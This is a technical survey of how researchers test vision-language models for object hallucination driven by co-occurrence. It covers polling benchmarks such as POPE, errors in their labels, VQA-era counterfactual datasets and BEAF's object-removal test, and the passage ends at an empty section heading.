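# Testing vision-language models for co-occurrence hallucination by inserting and removing objects in images

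## Object hallucination, co-occurrence and yes-or-no polling

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Suppose someone gives a VLM a photograph of a desk with a monitor, a mouse and a keyboard, and asks "Is there a keyboard in the image?" The model correctly answers "yes". An editor then erases the keyboard, fills the gap with bare desktop and leaves the monitor and mouse in place. When asked the same question about the edited picture, the model still answers "yes", which is now wrong.

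The desk example is an illustration, but researchers have recorded the same error with other objects. He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, erased the ball from a photograph of a tennis game, and the model still answered that there was a sports ball. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoHallusion*, show an exchange in which OpenAI's GPT-4V wrongly answers that an image contains bar stools, while LLaVA-1.6, an open model, answers correctly. The problem persists in newer models. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that ten models tended to describe an essential part of a familiar object as present after an editor had removed it.

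### From image to answer

*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) describes most VLMs as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors. An alignment module translates these vectors into "visual tokens", a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model takes the visual tokens and the question and produces the answer one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. For a yes-or-no question, the result depends almost entirely on whether "yes" or "no" gets the higher probability at the start of the answer.

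An expectation about keyboards can enter at two places in this chain, one of which is the image encoder. If the encoder learned from photographs in which keyboards usually lie in front of monitors, its vectors for a desk with a monitor may resemble those for a desk with both. It can also fail to represent an object at all. *Robust CLIP* (2024) shows cases in which LLaVA gives different answers about the same picture when fitted with different image encoders; with one encoder, it answers "no" to a question about people who are plainly visible. Wu and colleagues pasted out-of-place objects into scenes 1,024 pixels wide and found that GPT-4V-Turbo made fewer errors as the objects grew. On questions about existence, the edit produced a wrong answer 78.5% of the time when the objects were 100 pixels wide and 43.5% of the time when they were 400 pixels wide. They attribute this to the encoder's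 difficulty in representing small objects, not to any expectation about the scene.

The error can also arise in the language model, which has learned from many texts that mention monitors and keyboards together. Even if the visual tokens accurately represent a desk with no keyboard, the tokens for the monitor may be enough to make "yes" the more likely answer when the model is asked about a keyboard. In an experiment in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models given noise instead of images still averaged about 95% on questions about ordinary scenes, but did much worse on scenes built to contradict common sense. This shows only that the models could answer correctly without the images, and they may still use the images when they have them.

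### Hallucination, omission and two kinds of prior

Object hallucination means saying that an object is in an image when it is not. Saying that an object is absent when it is present is an omission. Some papers count omissions as hallucinations too, but it is useful to separate them because a model biased towards answering "yes" will hallucinate more and omit less. Expectations about a scene can cause both errors. In an example from *ORIC* (2025), GPT-4o recognises the mouse expected in an office but misses an unexpected train there (an omission). On a baseball field, it reports a sports ball that is not in the image (a hallucination).

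A co-occurrence prior is a learned expectation that one object is present because another object or the scene usually comes with it. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of causal diagrams. It treats co-occurrence as a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the output. Co-occurrence affects which objects appear together in images, and it also directly affects the model's answer. The correct route to the answer runs from the image to the output. The other route runs from the image back to the co-occurrence pattern and from there to the output, so the model can report a keyboard because the image contains a monitor, even if it contains no keyboard.

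A language prior is a tendency to give the answer that the words of the question make likely, whatever the image shows. In principle, it should survive when noise replaces the picture, whereas a co-occurrence prior needs the monitor to be visible. In practice, the two can overlap. In another exchange that Wu and colleagues print, GPT-4V first answers that no smartphone is visible. When the question itself introduces the companion object by first mentioning that there is a person in the image, GPT-4V answers that the person seems to be holding a smartphone.

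A given wrong answer may also have causes other than co-occurrence. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists co-occurrence, the model's uncertainty, and the object's position in the text as factors in object hallucination in generated descriptions.

### From counting captions to polling

The earlier standard measure was CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image captions. It comes in two versions:

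- CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_S = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

CHAIR needs rules to pick the objects out of free text, and its result depends heavily on the wording of the caption prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the average caption grew from about 64 to 91 words.

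POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) replaces the search for mistakes in a model's written text with polling questions. Each one is a yes-or-no question about a single object, such as "Is there a keyboard in the image?"

1. Take 500 photographs from the validation set of COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection in which human annotators marked objects of 80 classes.
2. For each photograph, choose three objects that the annotations list. The right answer to these questions is "yes".
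3. Choose three objects that the annotations do not list. The right answer to these is "no".
4. Put all six questions to the model and compare its answers with the labels.

Step 3 can choose absent objects in three ways. Random sampling draws any of them, popular sampling takes those that are most frequent in the whole dataset, and adversarial sampling takes those that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. In Xu and colleagues' example of a skier carrying a backpack, random sampling might yield a dog, popular sampling a table and adversarial sampling a snowboard. Because the adversarial rule ranks objects by how often they appear together, it favours objects that are common everywhere. Ranking by lift, which is how many times more often an object appears when another is present than it appears overall, corrects for that.

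All three versions use the same 1,500 "yes" questions, and each also has 1,500 "no" questions. Later work also uses POPE questions on images from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, which brings the total to 27,000 questions, according to *Mask What Matters* (2026).

Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial rules on a count of which objects four models invented in captions. In images with a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects were among the ten classes that most often accompany a dining table. This is a strong pattern, but it does not isolate co-occurrence, because some of those ten classes may simply be common across the dataset. Among all invented objects, 42% to 55% belonged to the ten most frequent classes.

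### Scores, old and new

POPE's metrics come from four counts. A true positive (TP) is a "yes" to a present object and a true negative (TN) is a "no" to an absent one. A false positive (FP) is a "yes" to an absent object, that is, an object hallucination. A false negative (FN) is a "no" to a present object, an omission. Then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ all questions
- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
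- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- yes rate = (TP + FP) ÷ all questions

Li and colleagues use F1 as the main score. It has an awkward property on a balanced test. A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, and its F1 is therefore 66.7%, which looks better than the coin-flip accuracy of 50% that it deserves. One needs the yes rate to catch this, and in 2023 there was a good deal to catch:

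| Model (2023) | Accuracy, random (%) | Accuracy, popular (%) | Accuracy, adversarial (%) | Yes rate, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.30 | 50.63 | 50.67 | 98.67 |
| LLaVA | 54.43 | 52.43 | 50.77 | 99.10 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.03 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100.00 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.83 | 68.30 | 66.60 | 66.67 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.73 | 81.37 | 74.37 | 68.97 |

The models in the first three rows answered "yes" to nearly any object, likely or unlikely, so their results are almost no evidence about co-occurrence. InstructBLIP's results are more informative. Its recall hardly changed between random and adversarial sampling, but its precision fell from 85.08% to 67.67%. These figures imply that it answered "yes" for about 16% of the absent objects under random sampling and about 45% under adversarial sampling.

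The same caution applies to the claim that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA, and the standard deviation of F1 was only 0.78 points, against 3.22 for CHAIR_I. But all four F1 values lie between 66.67 and 68.65, about what a model scores by always answering "yes", so the wording could not have changed them much.

The bias towards "yes" also depends on the type of question. In *H-POPE*, Pham and Schott (2024) asked three models about objects and about their colour, material and shape. The models again favoured "yes" for objects, but for attributes they answered "no" more often than "yes" in most settings. Under random sampling, mPLUG-Owl's yes rate was 93% on objects and 45% on attributes. A language prior can therefore be specific to a type of question, and a yes rate measured on one type should not be assumed to hold for another.

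POPE scores have since converged. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) lists POPE accuracies of 88.84% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 89.11% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Both models drop to 58.14% on PVFH-Bench's own core test, whose questions contain a false premise. Errors in POPE's labels account for much of the remaining 11% on that benchmark.

### Errors in the labels

For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. The errors were very uneven.

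| Original POPE label | Label confirmed (%) | Label wrong (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| "No", random | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| "No", popular | 93.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| "No", all three | 94.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

Most wrong "yes" labels came from mistaking a similar or related object for the one in question. In one photograph, the annotators had marked a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Wrong "no" labels came from things that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

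By these figures, a person who read every photograph correctly would agree with 76.9% to 90.7% of the original "yes" labels, depending on how the ambiguous cases were judged, and with 94.0% to 98.3% of the "no" labels, for an average accuracy of roughly 85.5% to 94.5%. The two Qwen3-VL scores fall within this range, so POPE with its original labels can no longer show whether such a model reads photographs better or worse than a careful person.

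It can even reward hallucination. Of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-26B had the best mean F1 on the original labels, with 1,402 of the 1,500 "yes" questions counted as correct. But according to the new annotators, at most about 1,360 of the 1,500 objects are in the pictures, so at least about 40 of the answers counted as correct affirmed objects they judged absent. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell to tenth place, and Ovis2-4B, which answers "yes" less readily, rose from third to first.

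*SpecLook* (2026) gives a more recent count for a system that can answer after a single view of the image. Of 234 single-view answers that POPE marked wrong, 137 are right under the corrected labels, 41 are dropped because the questions are ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong. Anyone who still uses POPE should use the corrected labels, but the corrected set no longer has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, which makes accuracy harder to interpret. The test also remains close to saturation, since many models score above 90% on both present and absent objects.

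Missing annotations are a particular problem for testing co-occurrence, because an object that usually accompanies a scene is also the one most likely to be there unannotated. A model that reports a keyboard on a desk may be right even if the annotations don't list one. *SpurLens* (2025), which searches for visual cues that trigger hallucinations, leaves keyboards, dining tables and sports balls out of its final analysis of COCO because they often appear in the photographs without an annotation.

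### What unedited photographs leave open

Even with perfect labels, a correct answer may not show that a model detected the object, because the other objects in the photograph can give the answer away. Suppose 90 of 100 pictures of desks with monitors also include a keyboard. Asked whether there is a keyboard, a model that answered "yes" whenever there was a monitor would be right 90 times, and those correct answers would be the same as those of a model that had detected the keyboard. He and colleagues illustrate this with their tennis photograph. The "yes" to the sports ball was correct, and it became clear that the answer did not depend on the ball only after they had erased it.

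Questions about absent objects can also fail to reveal a co-occurrence prior. For the same tennis scene, a standard polling question is whether the image contains a horse. Nothing in the picture suggests a horse, so a model can easily answer "no" even if it relies on co-occurrence.

Adversarial sampling was meant to fix this, and it does select more plausible objects to ask about. But the adversarial and random scores come from questions about different objects, such as a snowboard and a dog. These objects differ in size, in how often they appear in training data and in how easily a model could mistake something else for them (skis look more like a snowboard than like a dog). Any of these differences could raise the number of false "yes" answers. *SpurLens* instead holds the object fixed and compares photographs. It finds, for instance, more hallucinated birds in photographs with a feeder.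 This is better evidence, although photographs with and without feeders also differ in background, distance and much else.

Li and colleagues checked whether the polling answers match what a model writes when it describes the image freely, and found that they match closely. InstructBLIP mentioned 664 of the probed objects in its captions and answered "yes" to every one. This is reassuring about the question format but doesn't identify the cause of hallucination, since the same expectation could lead a model both to mention the keyboard in its caption and to answer "yes" when asked about it.

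In the photographs, the scene and the object never vary separately. Moon and colleagues point out that if two objects always appear together, no choice of questions can establish which of them the model responds to. The remedy is to ask the same question about the original image and a counterfactual image, an edited copy that differs in one object. If the question is whether there is a keyboard, the right answer is "yes" with the keyboard on the desk and "no" with it erased, while the monitor, mouse, lighting and wording stay the same. A model that answers from the monitor alone gives the same answer both times, so it gets one wrong.

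## Language priors and counterfactual samples in earlier visual question answering

The practice of asking the same question about two versions of an image is older than today's VLMs. It comes from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task along with a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Models of that time learned to answer questions from this dataset alone and typically chose from a fixed list of its 1,000 to 3,000 most frequent answers. If one kind of question usually had the same answer in the dataset, a model could learn to give that answer while making little use of the image.

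### Pairs of similar photographs

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Some yes-or-no questions were even more predictable, because the people who wrote them could see the photograph and rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless it was there. A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the image, would have scored 87%.

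Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers across the dataset would not have solved the problem. In the original data, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". A model can learn both patterns even if the totals balance, so the balance has to hold for each question. (POPE balances only the totals.) Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 to achieve this:

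1. Take a photograph, a question and its answer from the original dataset.
2. Find the 24 most similar photographs, measured by the distance between feature vectors from an image network.
3. Ask a crowd worker to pick one for which the question still makes sense but has a different answer.
4. Collect ten new answers for that photograph and use the most common one as its label.

Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. Often the object was so small that the similar photographs didn't contain it, or the question needed something rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the ten new answers still produced the original answer. The finished dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

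MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, scored 60.36% on the original questions and 54.22% on the balanced ones when trained on the original data. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. Training on the balanced data raised its overall score on the balanced questions to 59.14%, although that training set was also about twice as large.

Goyal and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how often another model, HieCoAtt, answered correctly for both photographs in a pair, an early form of paired accuracy. It did so for 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9%. After training on balanced data, the figures were 17.7% and 49.4%. These results cover every type of question, including counts and colours, so they shouldn't be compared with paired accuracy on a yes-or-no test, where independent coin flips would get both answers right 25% of the time.

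VQA v2 weakens language priors, but it can leave a co-occurrence prior undetected because the two photographs in a pair differ in more than one object. Suppose the question is "Is there a keyboard?" and the pair shows a desk with a keyboard and monitor and a desk with only a lamp and some books. A model that answers "yes" whenever it detects a monitor gets both right. Changing one object at a time would have exposed this prior. Peng Zhang and colleagues did something close to this in 2016, when they asked people to alter clip-art scenes until the answer to a yes-or-no question changed. Goyal and colleagues wrote that such fine-grained editing was not possible in real images.

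### Test answers that differ from the training answers

Even with balanced pairs, the training and test questions of VQA v2 had similar answers, so any priors left in the training data also helped on the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) therefore divided the existing questions into new training and test sets to create VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors).

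VQA-CP groups questions that share both their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if both answers are "white" and into another if both are "black". Each whole group then goes to either training or testing. An algorithm assigned the groups so that nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training, and it stopped when the test set held about a third of the data. The version made from VQA v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. A model that learns "white" as the usual colour will often be wrong on the test set, even though it has seen black objects in training.

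| Model | All, VQA v2 (%) | All, VQA-CP v2 (%) | Yes/no, VQA v2 (%) | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Model that reads only the question | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

The yes-or-no scores are the most informative because random guessing would get about half of these questions right, and SAN and MCB, which both take the image as input, did worse. Poor image recognition alone would not push a model below chance, so both must have been following the answers in the training data.

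On VQA-CP v1, accuracy on questions beginning "Is there a" fell by about 70% in every model that Agrawal and colleagues tested. The usual answer to these questions was "no" in training, but the correct answer in the test set was "yes", so the models missed objects that were present. The early VLMs on POPE mostly made the opposite error and hallucinated objects. A language prior can bias answers toward either "yes" or "no", depending on the training data.

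Agrawal and colleagues also built GVQA, a model that answers yes-or-no questions using separate components to extract the concept from the question, recognise concepts in the image, and compare them. GVQA reached 57.99% on the yes-or-no questions of VQA-CP v2, against 38.35% for SAN, the model it is based on. But it scored 3.78 points lower than SAN on VQA v2, where the priors still helped. Neither result is evidence about associations between objects such as monitors and keyboards, since VQA-CP changes which answers go with which questions, not the photographs.

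### Removing objects from photographs

Meanwhile, researchers had begun editing photographs to test other vision models. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) pasted an object from one random image into another and ran object detectors on the result. When an elephant was pasted into a living room, the detector missed it in many positions. The elephant's presence also made the detector miss a cup and some books elsewhere in the picture and label a chair as a couch. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) studied the effects of context on image classifiers and on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel.

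Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz brought object removal to VQA in *Towards Causal VQA* (2019). They automatically edited photographs from VQA v2 with a generative inpainter, a network that fills a masked region with plausible content. The photographs come from COCO, whose annotations include object outlines.

In their first dataset, IV-VQA (invariant VQA), the removed object has nothing to do with the question, and the answer should stay the same. If the question is about the colour of a surfboard, for example, the edit can remove the surfer. Four rules decide what the inpainter may remove:

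- The object must belong to one of COCO's 80 classes, and neither the question nor the answer may mention it. A word list maps everyday terms to the classes, so that "biker" counts as a person.
- Its largest instance must cover less than 10% of the image, because larger removals left the picture heavily distorted.
- It must cover less than 10% of the object that the question or answer mentions. The overlap is the area shared by the two masks divided by the area of the mentioned object's mask, after slightly enlarging both masks.
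- All ten human answers to the original question must agree.

The inpainter then removes every instance of the object. This produced 376,511 edited examples, of which 108,239 are in the test set.

The second dataset, CV-VQA (covariant VQA), uses counting questions. The inpainter removes one instance of the counted object, so the right answer drops by one. The instance must again cover less than 10% of the image, but here it must not overlap the other instances at all. The number of outlined objects must also match the human count. CV-VQA is much smaller, with 12,696 edited examples, 3,743 of them for testing.

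Agarwal and colleagues tested a plain model (CNN+LSTM), one with an attention mechanism (SAAA) and one that breaks a question into steps (SNMN). An answer counts as flipped in IV-VQA if it changes after the edit, and in CV-VQA if the new answer is not exactly one less than the old one.

| Model | Accuracy on originals, IV-VQA (%) | Flipped, IV-VQA (%) | Right to wrong, IV-VQA (%) | Wrong to right, IV-VQA (%) | Accuracy on originals, CV-VQA (%) | Flipped, CV-VQA (%) |
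|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 60.21 | 17.89 | 7.44 | 6.93 | 39.38 | 81.41 |
| SAAA | 70.26 | 7.85 | 3.47 | 2.79 | 49.90 | 78.44 |
| SNMN | 66.04 | 6.52 | 2.85 | 2.55 | 47.95 | 78.92 |

On IV-VQA, SNMN was less accurate than SAAA but its answers flipped less often, so higher accuracy on the original images did not guarantee more stable answers. On CV-VQA, the two models' answers flipped about equally often.

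Wrong labels explain few of the IV-VQA flips. Three people checked 4,960 edited examples on which at least one model had flipped, and all three agreed that the original answer still held for 91.3% of them. The inpainting itself is harder to rule out as a cause. For CNN+LSTM, the share of answers that went from right to wrong was about 7% when the removed object covered less than 1% of the image and 8.7% when it covered 9% to 10%. That is some evidence against simple damage to the picture, which should grow with the size of the edit. But a model may also be so unsure of some answers that any small change to the image changes them. Only a control edit, such as repainting a patch of empty background, can distinguish that from a reaction to the missing object.

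Agarwal and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the answers that went from wrong to right. The models could choose from 3,000 answers, so they calculated that a random disturbance should produce the right one in only about 0.013% of cases, compared with the 6.93% observed for CNN+LSTM. This assumes that a disturbed model is equally likely to pick any of the 3,000. But a question such as "Is there a cat?" has only two plausible answers, so a model that changes a wrong answer will nearly always give the right one.

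The flip rate also does not measure co-occurrence alone, because the rules allow the removal of any object that the question does not mention, whether or not it usually appears with the one mentioned. Some of the printed examples look like co-occurrence. The models failed to recognise a kitchen when a bowl was in view, but named it correctly once the bowl was gone. Others look more like confusion between similar objects. When the inpainter removed some dogs, the models correctly stopped reporting a cat, probably because they had mistaken the dogs for one.

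The CV-VQA figures of around 80% also need care, because they include counts that were already wrong before the edit. Answers that went from right to wrong make up 29% to 32% of the edited examples. Compared with the accuracy on the originals, this suggests very roughly that models that counted correctly before the removal also counted correctly after it about a third of the time. Even the right-to-wrong changes may have little to do with context, since a model that answers "2" to a picture of two giraffes and again after one is removed may simply count badly.

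The edit closest to later tests removes the only dog from a picture, so the correct count becomes zero. In one printed example, models that had found the dog failed to answer zero after it was removed. Agarwal and colleagues noted that this kind of edit would also suit questions about whether an object is present, but they chose counting. They also fine-tuned models on the edited images, which made the models' answers more consistent.

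### Counterfactual samples for training

*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) creates counterfactual samples mainly for training. Its method, CSS, applies to models that first run an object detector, which turns the image into a list of regions with a feature vector for each. CSS "masks" an object by leaving its vector out of the list, without editing pixels.

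This example uses the desk image again, with the question "Is there a keyboard in the image?" and the training answer "yes". The scores below are made up, but the steps are those of CSS.

1. **Choose candidates.** CSS compares the nouns in the question and answer with the names of the detected objects and keeps the closest matches. Here these might be the keyboard, the monitor and the mouse.
2. **Score each candidate.** The score shows how strongly the probability of "yes" responds to the object's feature vector. Formally, s(a, vᵢ) is the sum of the components of the gradient of P(a) with respect to vᵢ, where a is the training answer and vᵢ the vector of object i. Suppose the keyboard scores 2.0, the monitor 0.8 and the mouse 0.2.
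3. **Choose the critical objects.** CSS converts the scores into shares by dividing exp(s) for each object by the sum of exp(s) over all candidates. It then takes objects from the top until their shares add up to more than 0.65. The keyboard alone has a share of 0.68, so it is the only critical object.
4. **Mask them.** The new training sample contains every region except the keyboard.
5. **Assign an answer.** CSS shows the model only the critical objects, here the keyboard, and asks the question. If "yes" is among the model's top answers, CSS removes "yes" from the correct answers for the masked sample.
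6. **Train on both.** The model learns from the original sample with the answer "yes" and from the masked sample without it.

CSS can also mask the critical word in the question, which is the word that contributes most to the answer, apart from the opening "Is there a". The question becomes "Is there a … in the image?", and CSS again removes "yes" from the correct answers if the model could give it from the image and the critical word. CSS makes only one of the two changes to each sample, and an even mix of the two worked best.

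In step 5, CSS gives the masked sample a target of zero for every answer, including "no", so the model learns that "yes" is wrong but not which answer is correct.

A strong co-occurrence prior can also make the label false, because CSS relies on the model to identify the evidence and the prior can lead it to the wrong object. If the first two scores were swapped, the monitor would get 2.0 and the keyboard 0.8. The monitor would then be the only critical object, so CSS would mask it and leave the keyboard in. If the model then answered "yes" from the monitor alone in step 5, CSS would remove "yes" from the correct answers for a sample that still contains a keyboard.

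CSS nevertheless raised scores on VQA-CP v2, especially when combined with LMH. LMH trains a second model that sees only the question and combines the two models' predictions during training, so that the main model concentrates on questions that can't be answered from the words alone. It discards the second model at test time. CSS raised LMH's accuracy from 52.45% to 58.95%. Masking only objects gave 58.23%, and masking only words gave 56.66%. Without LMH or a similar method, the gain was small. UpDn, the underlying model, went from 39.68% to 41.16%. On VQA v2, where training and test answers have similar distributions, CSS lowered LMH's accuracy from 61.64% to 59.91%.

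*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces a successor, CSST, that masks critical objects more completely. Detected regions often overlap, so part of the keyboard may still be visible in the region around the mouse. CSST therefore also masks any region that overlaps a critical object by 60% or more, measured as shared area divided by combined area. It replaces the all-or-nothing labels with graded ones. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 from the critical objects alone, the target for "yes" in the masked sample is 0.1. CSST also adds contrastive training, which teaches the model to distinguish original samples from similar-looking masked ones. LMH with CSST reached 61.66% on VQA-CP v2 and did slightly better than plain LMH on VQA v2. On GQA-OOD, a different dataset that tests rare answers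 separately, the same version gained only about 1.5 points overall.

### Changing the training data

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, object to comparing such results with those of other methods. VQA-CP was meant to test whether a model trained on skewed answers could avoid relying on them. Generating extra training samples changes the skew, so a higher score may reflect only a weaker prior in the training data. They therefore list CSS in their results but do not compare their own method with it directly.

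CSS makes its samples from the training images alone and uses nothing from the test. This does not answer the objection, which is about what the score measures. It is a fair defence if the aim is a better model, and a developer may not care where the improvement came from.

CF-VQA, a method by Niu and colleagues, leaves the training data unchanged and corrects the model's answers afterwards. It calculates how strongly the model favours each answer given the question and the image, then subtracts how strongly the model would favour that answer if it had read only the question. If an image shows green bananas and the question asks what colour they are, the model would favour "yellow" from the question alone, and the subtraction removes that advantage.

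CF-VQA's subtraction works against a language prior, but it would not remove a co-occurrence prior. The score it subtracts does not include the monitor's effect, so that effect stays in the result as if it were proper visual evidence.

Most of CF-VQA's improvement was on yes-or-no questions. Its best version on UpDn raised accuracy on these from 42.27% to 91.15%, while accuracy rose about one point on counting questions and fell about one point on the rest. Niu and colleagues infer from the large yes-or-no gain that language bias affects different types of question differently. Adding CSS to LMH also produced uneven gains of 14.6 points on yes-or-no questions, 5.0 on counting and 2.7 on the rest.

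A less flattering explanation is that the models learned to reverse their language priors. The most common training answer is right for only 19% of VQA-CP's yes-or-no test questions, so the opposite answer must be right for most of the others, and a model that reversed its prior would score well without looking at the image. The results show some sign of this. CF-VQA got 91.15% of the yes-or-no questions right on VQA-CP v2 but only 82.51% on VQA v2, and LMH with CSS got 84.37% and 73.25%. The comparison is rough because the two tests contain different questions, but a model that relied only on the image would have no obvious reason to do better when the training answers are misleading.

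### From training samples to tests

Later tests of VLMs keep the paired question from VQA v2 and the pixel edits from Agarwal and colleagues. They also have the same practical limits on the size and overlap of the objects they remove. VQA-CP is harder to carry over because it requires control over the answers in a model's training data, which someone testing a finished VLM rarely has.

CSS and these tests are both called counterfactual, but CSS masks feature vectors to train a model, and it needs the model's gradients to choose which vectors to mask. A test with edited pixels can be given to any model that accepts an image, including closed models such as GPT-4V. The test's correct answer also doesn't depend on the model. CSS infers from the model's own predictions that "yes" should no longer count as correct, whereas someone who has erased the only keyboard from a photograph, and checked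 that it is gone, knows that the answer is "no".

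## Removing an object and asking whether it is still there

BEAF, short for "before-after", applies this idea to VLMs. Moon and colleagues presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024 and built it from POPE's 500 COCO photographs and the objects in its questions. They made separate copies of each photograph, erasing every instance of a different object class in each copy, such as all the chairs. An inpainter produced a first version of each edit, and human annotators repaired or rejected the poor ones. This gave 1,727 edited images, about 3.5 per photograph.

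The questions have the form "Is there a chair in this image?" and cover both objects that POPE lists as present and objects it lists as absent. The original and edited images together give 26,118 image-question pairs. The right answer is "no" for 68% of them, because each removal turns a "yes" into a "no" while the absent objects stay absent. BEAF may also contain some of POPE's wrong labels, since its questions are about the same objects in the same photographs.

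### The four outcomes in BEAF

Moon and colleagues name the possible combinations of answers about a removed object as follows:

| | "No" after removal (right) | "Yes" after removal (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" before removal (right) | True Understanding | Stubbornness, "yes" both times |
| "No" before removal (wrong) | Stubbornness, "no" both times | Ignorance |

True Understanding is the same measure as paired accuracy. A model that answers "yes" both times is right about the original image but hallucinates the chair after it is removed. A model that answers "no" both times misses the chair in the original image and is right about the edited one only because the chair is gone. Ignorance means getting both images wrong. Each outcome is a percentage of all questions about removed objects, so the four percentages add up to 100%.

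The remaining measure, indecision, is the percentage of questions about objects the edit left alone that a model answers correctly for one version of the image and incorrectly for the other. Removing the chairs, for example, doesn't change the right answer about the table.

Moon and colleagues tested six models, all from 2023. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall they report for the whole dataset.

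| Model | True Understanding (%) | "Yes" both times (%) | "No" both times (%) | Ignorance (%) | Indecision (%) | Yes rate for removed objects, before → after (%) | Yes rate for all absent objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 96.4 → 72.2 | about 34 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 95.5 → 84.7 | about 39 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 93.9 → 61.4 | about 25 |
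| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 84.8 → 51.9 | about 17 |
| Shikra-7B | 52.7 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 83.9 → 31.6 | about 12 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 96.7 → 72.1 | about 42 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" for 96.4% of the objects when they were in the image and for 72.2% after they were removed. It still reported three in four of the objects it had correctly said were present before removal. Shikra, which had the best score, still reported more than a third.

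A general bias towards "yes" explains only part of this. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" for roughly 34% of all absent objects, including those that were never in the photograph, which is less than half its rate for removed objects. In all six models, the rate for removed objects was 1.7 to 3 times the rate for all absent objects.

Co-occurrence could explain the difference, since a removed chair belonged in its room, whereas many of POPE's absent objects are sampled at random. Traces of the edit could also contribute. Moon, Nam and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for “BEAF”* that a standard object detector no longer found 96% of the removed objects. The 4% it still found are too few to explain the difference, but a detector can miss fainter traces, such as a shadow.

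Before the edit, InstructBLIP-7B and Shikra missed about the same share of objects (15% and 16%), but after it InstructBLIP-7B reported 52% of the removed objects as still present and Shikra only 32%. A greater readiness to answer "no" therefore does not fully explain Shikra's lead. Moon and colleagues suggest that Shikra benefits from its training on the locations of objects. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

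Ordinary accuracy hides much of the problem. LLaVA-1.5-13B has an accuracy of 74.9% on the same data, but a program that answered "no" to every question would score 68%. A good score on a general test such as VQA v2 doesn't guarantee a good result on removed objects either. Of the three 7B models with a published VQA v2 score, mPLUG-Owl2 had the highest reported accuracy (79.4%) and the lowest True Understanding, while Shikra had the lowest accuracy (77.4%) and the highest True Understanding. With only three models and a spread of two points, this is weak evidence for the negative correlation that Moon and colleagues see.

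Indecision was low, at 5% to 7%. This suggests that inpainting by itself rarely changes an answer, but the result is not a proper control. Many of the questions are about objects unrelated to the scene, and a model can keep answering "no" to those even when the edit badly damages the image. Some of the changed answers may also be real co-occurrence effects, if the edit removed an object that the model had been using as a clue.

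### What the answer about a book depends on

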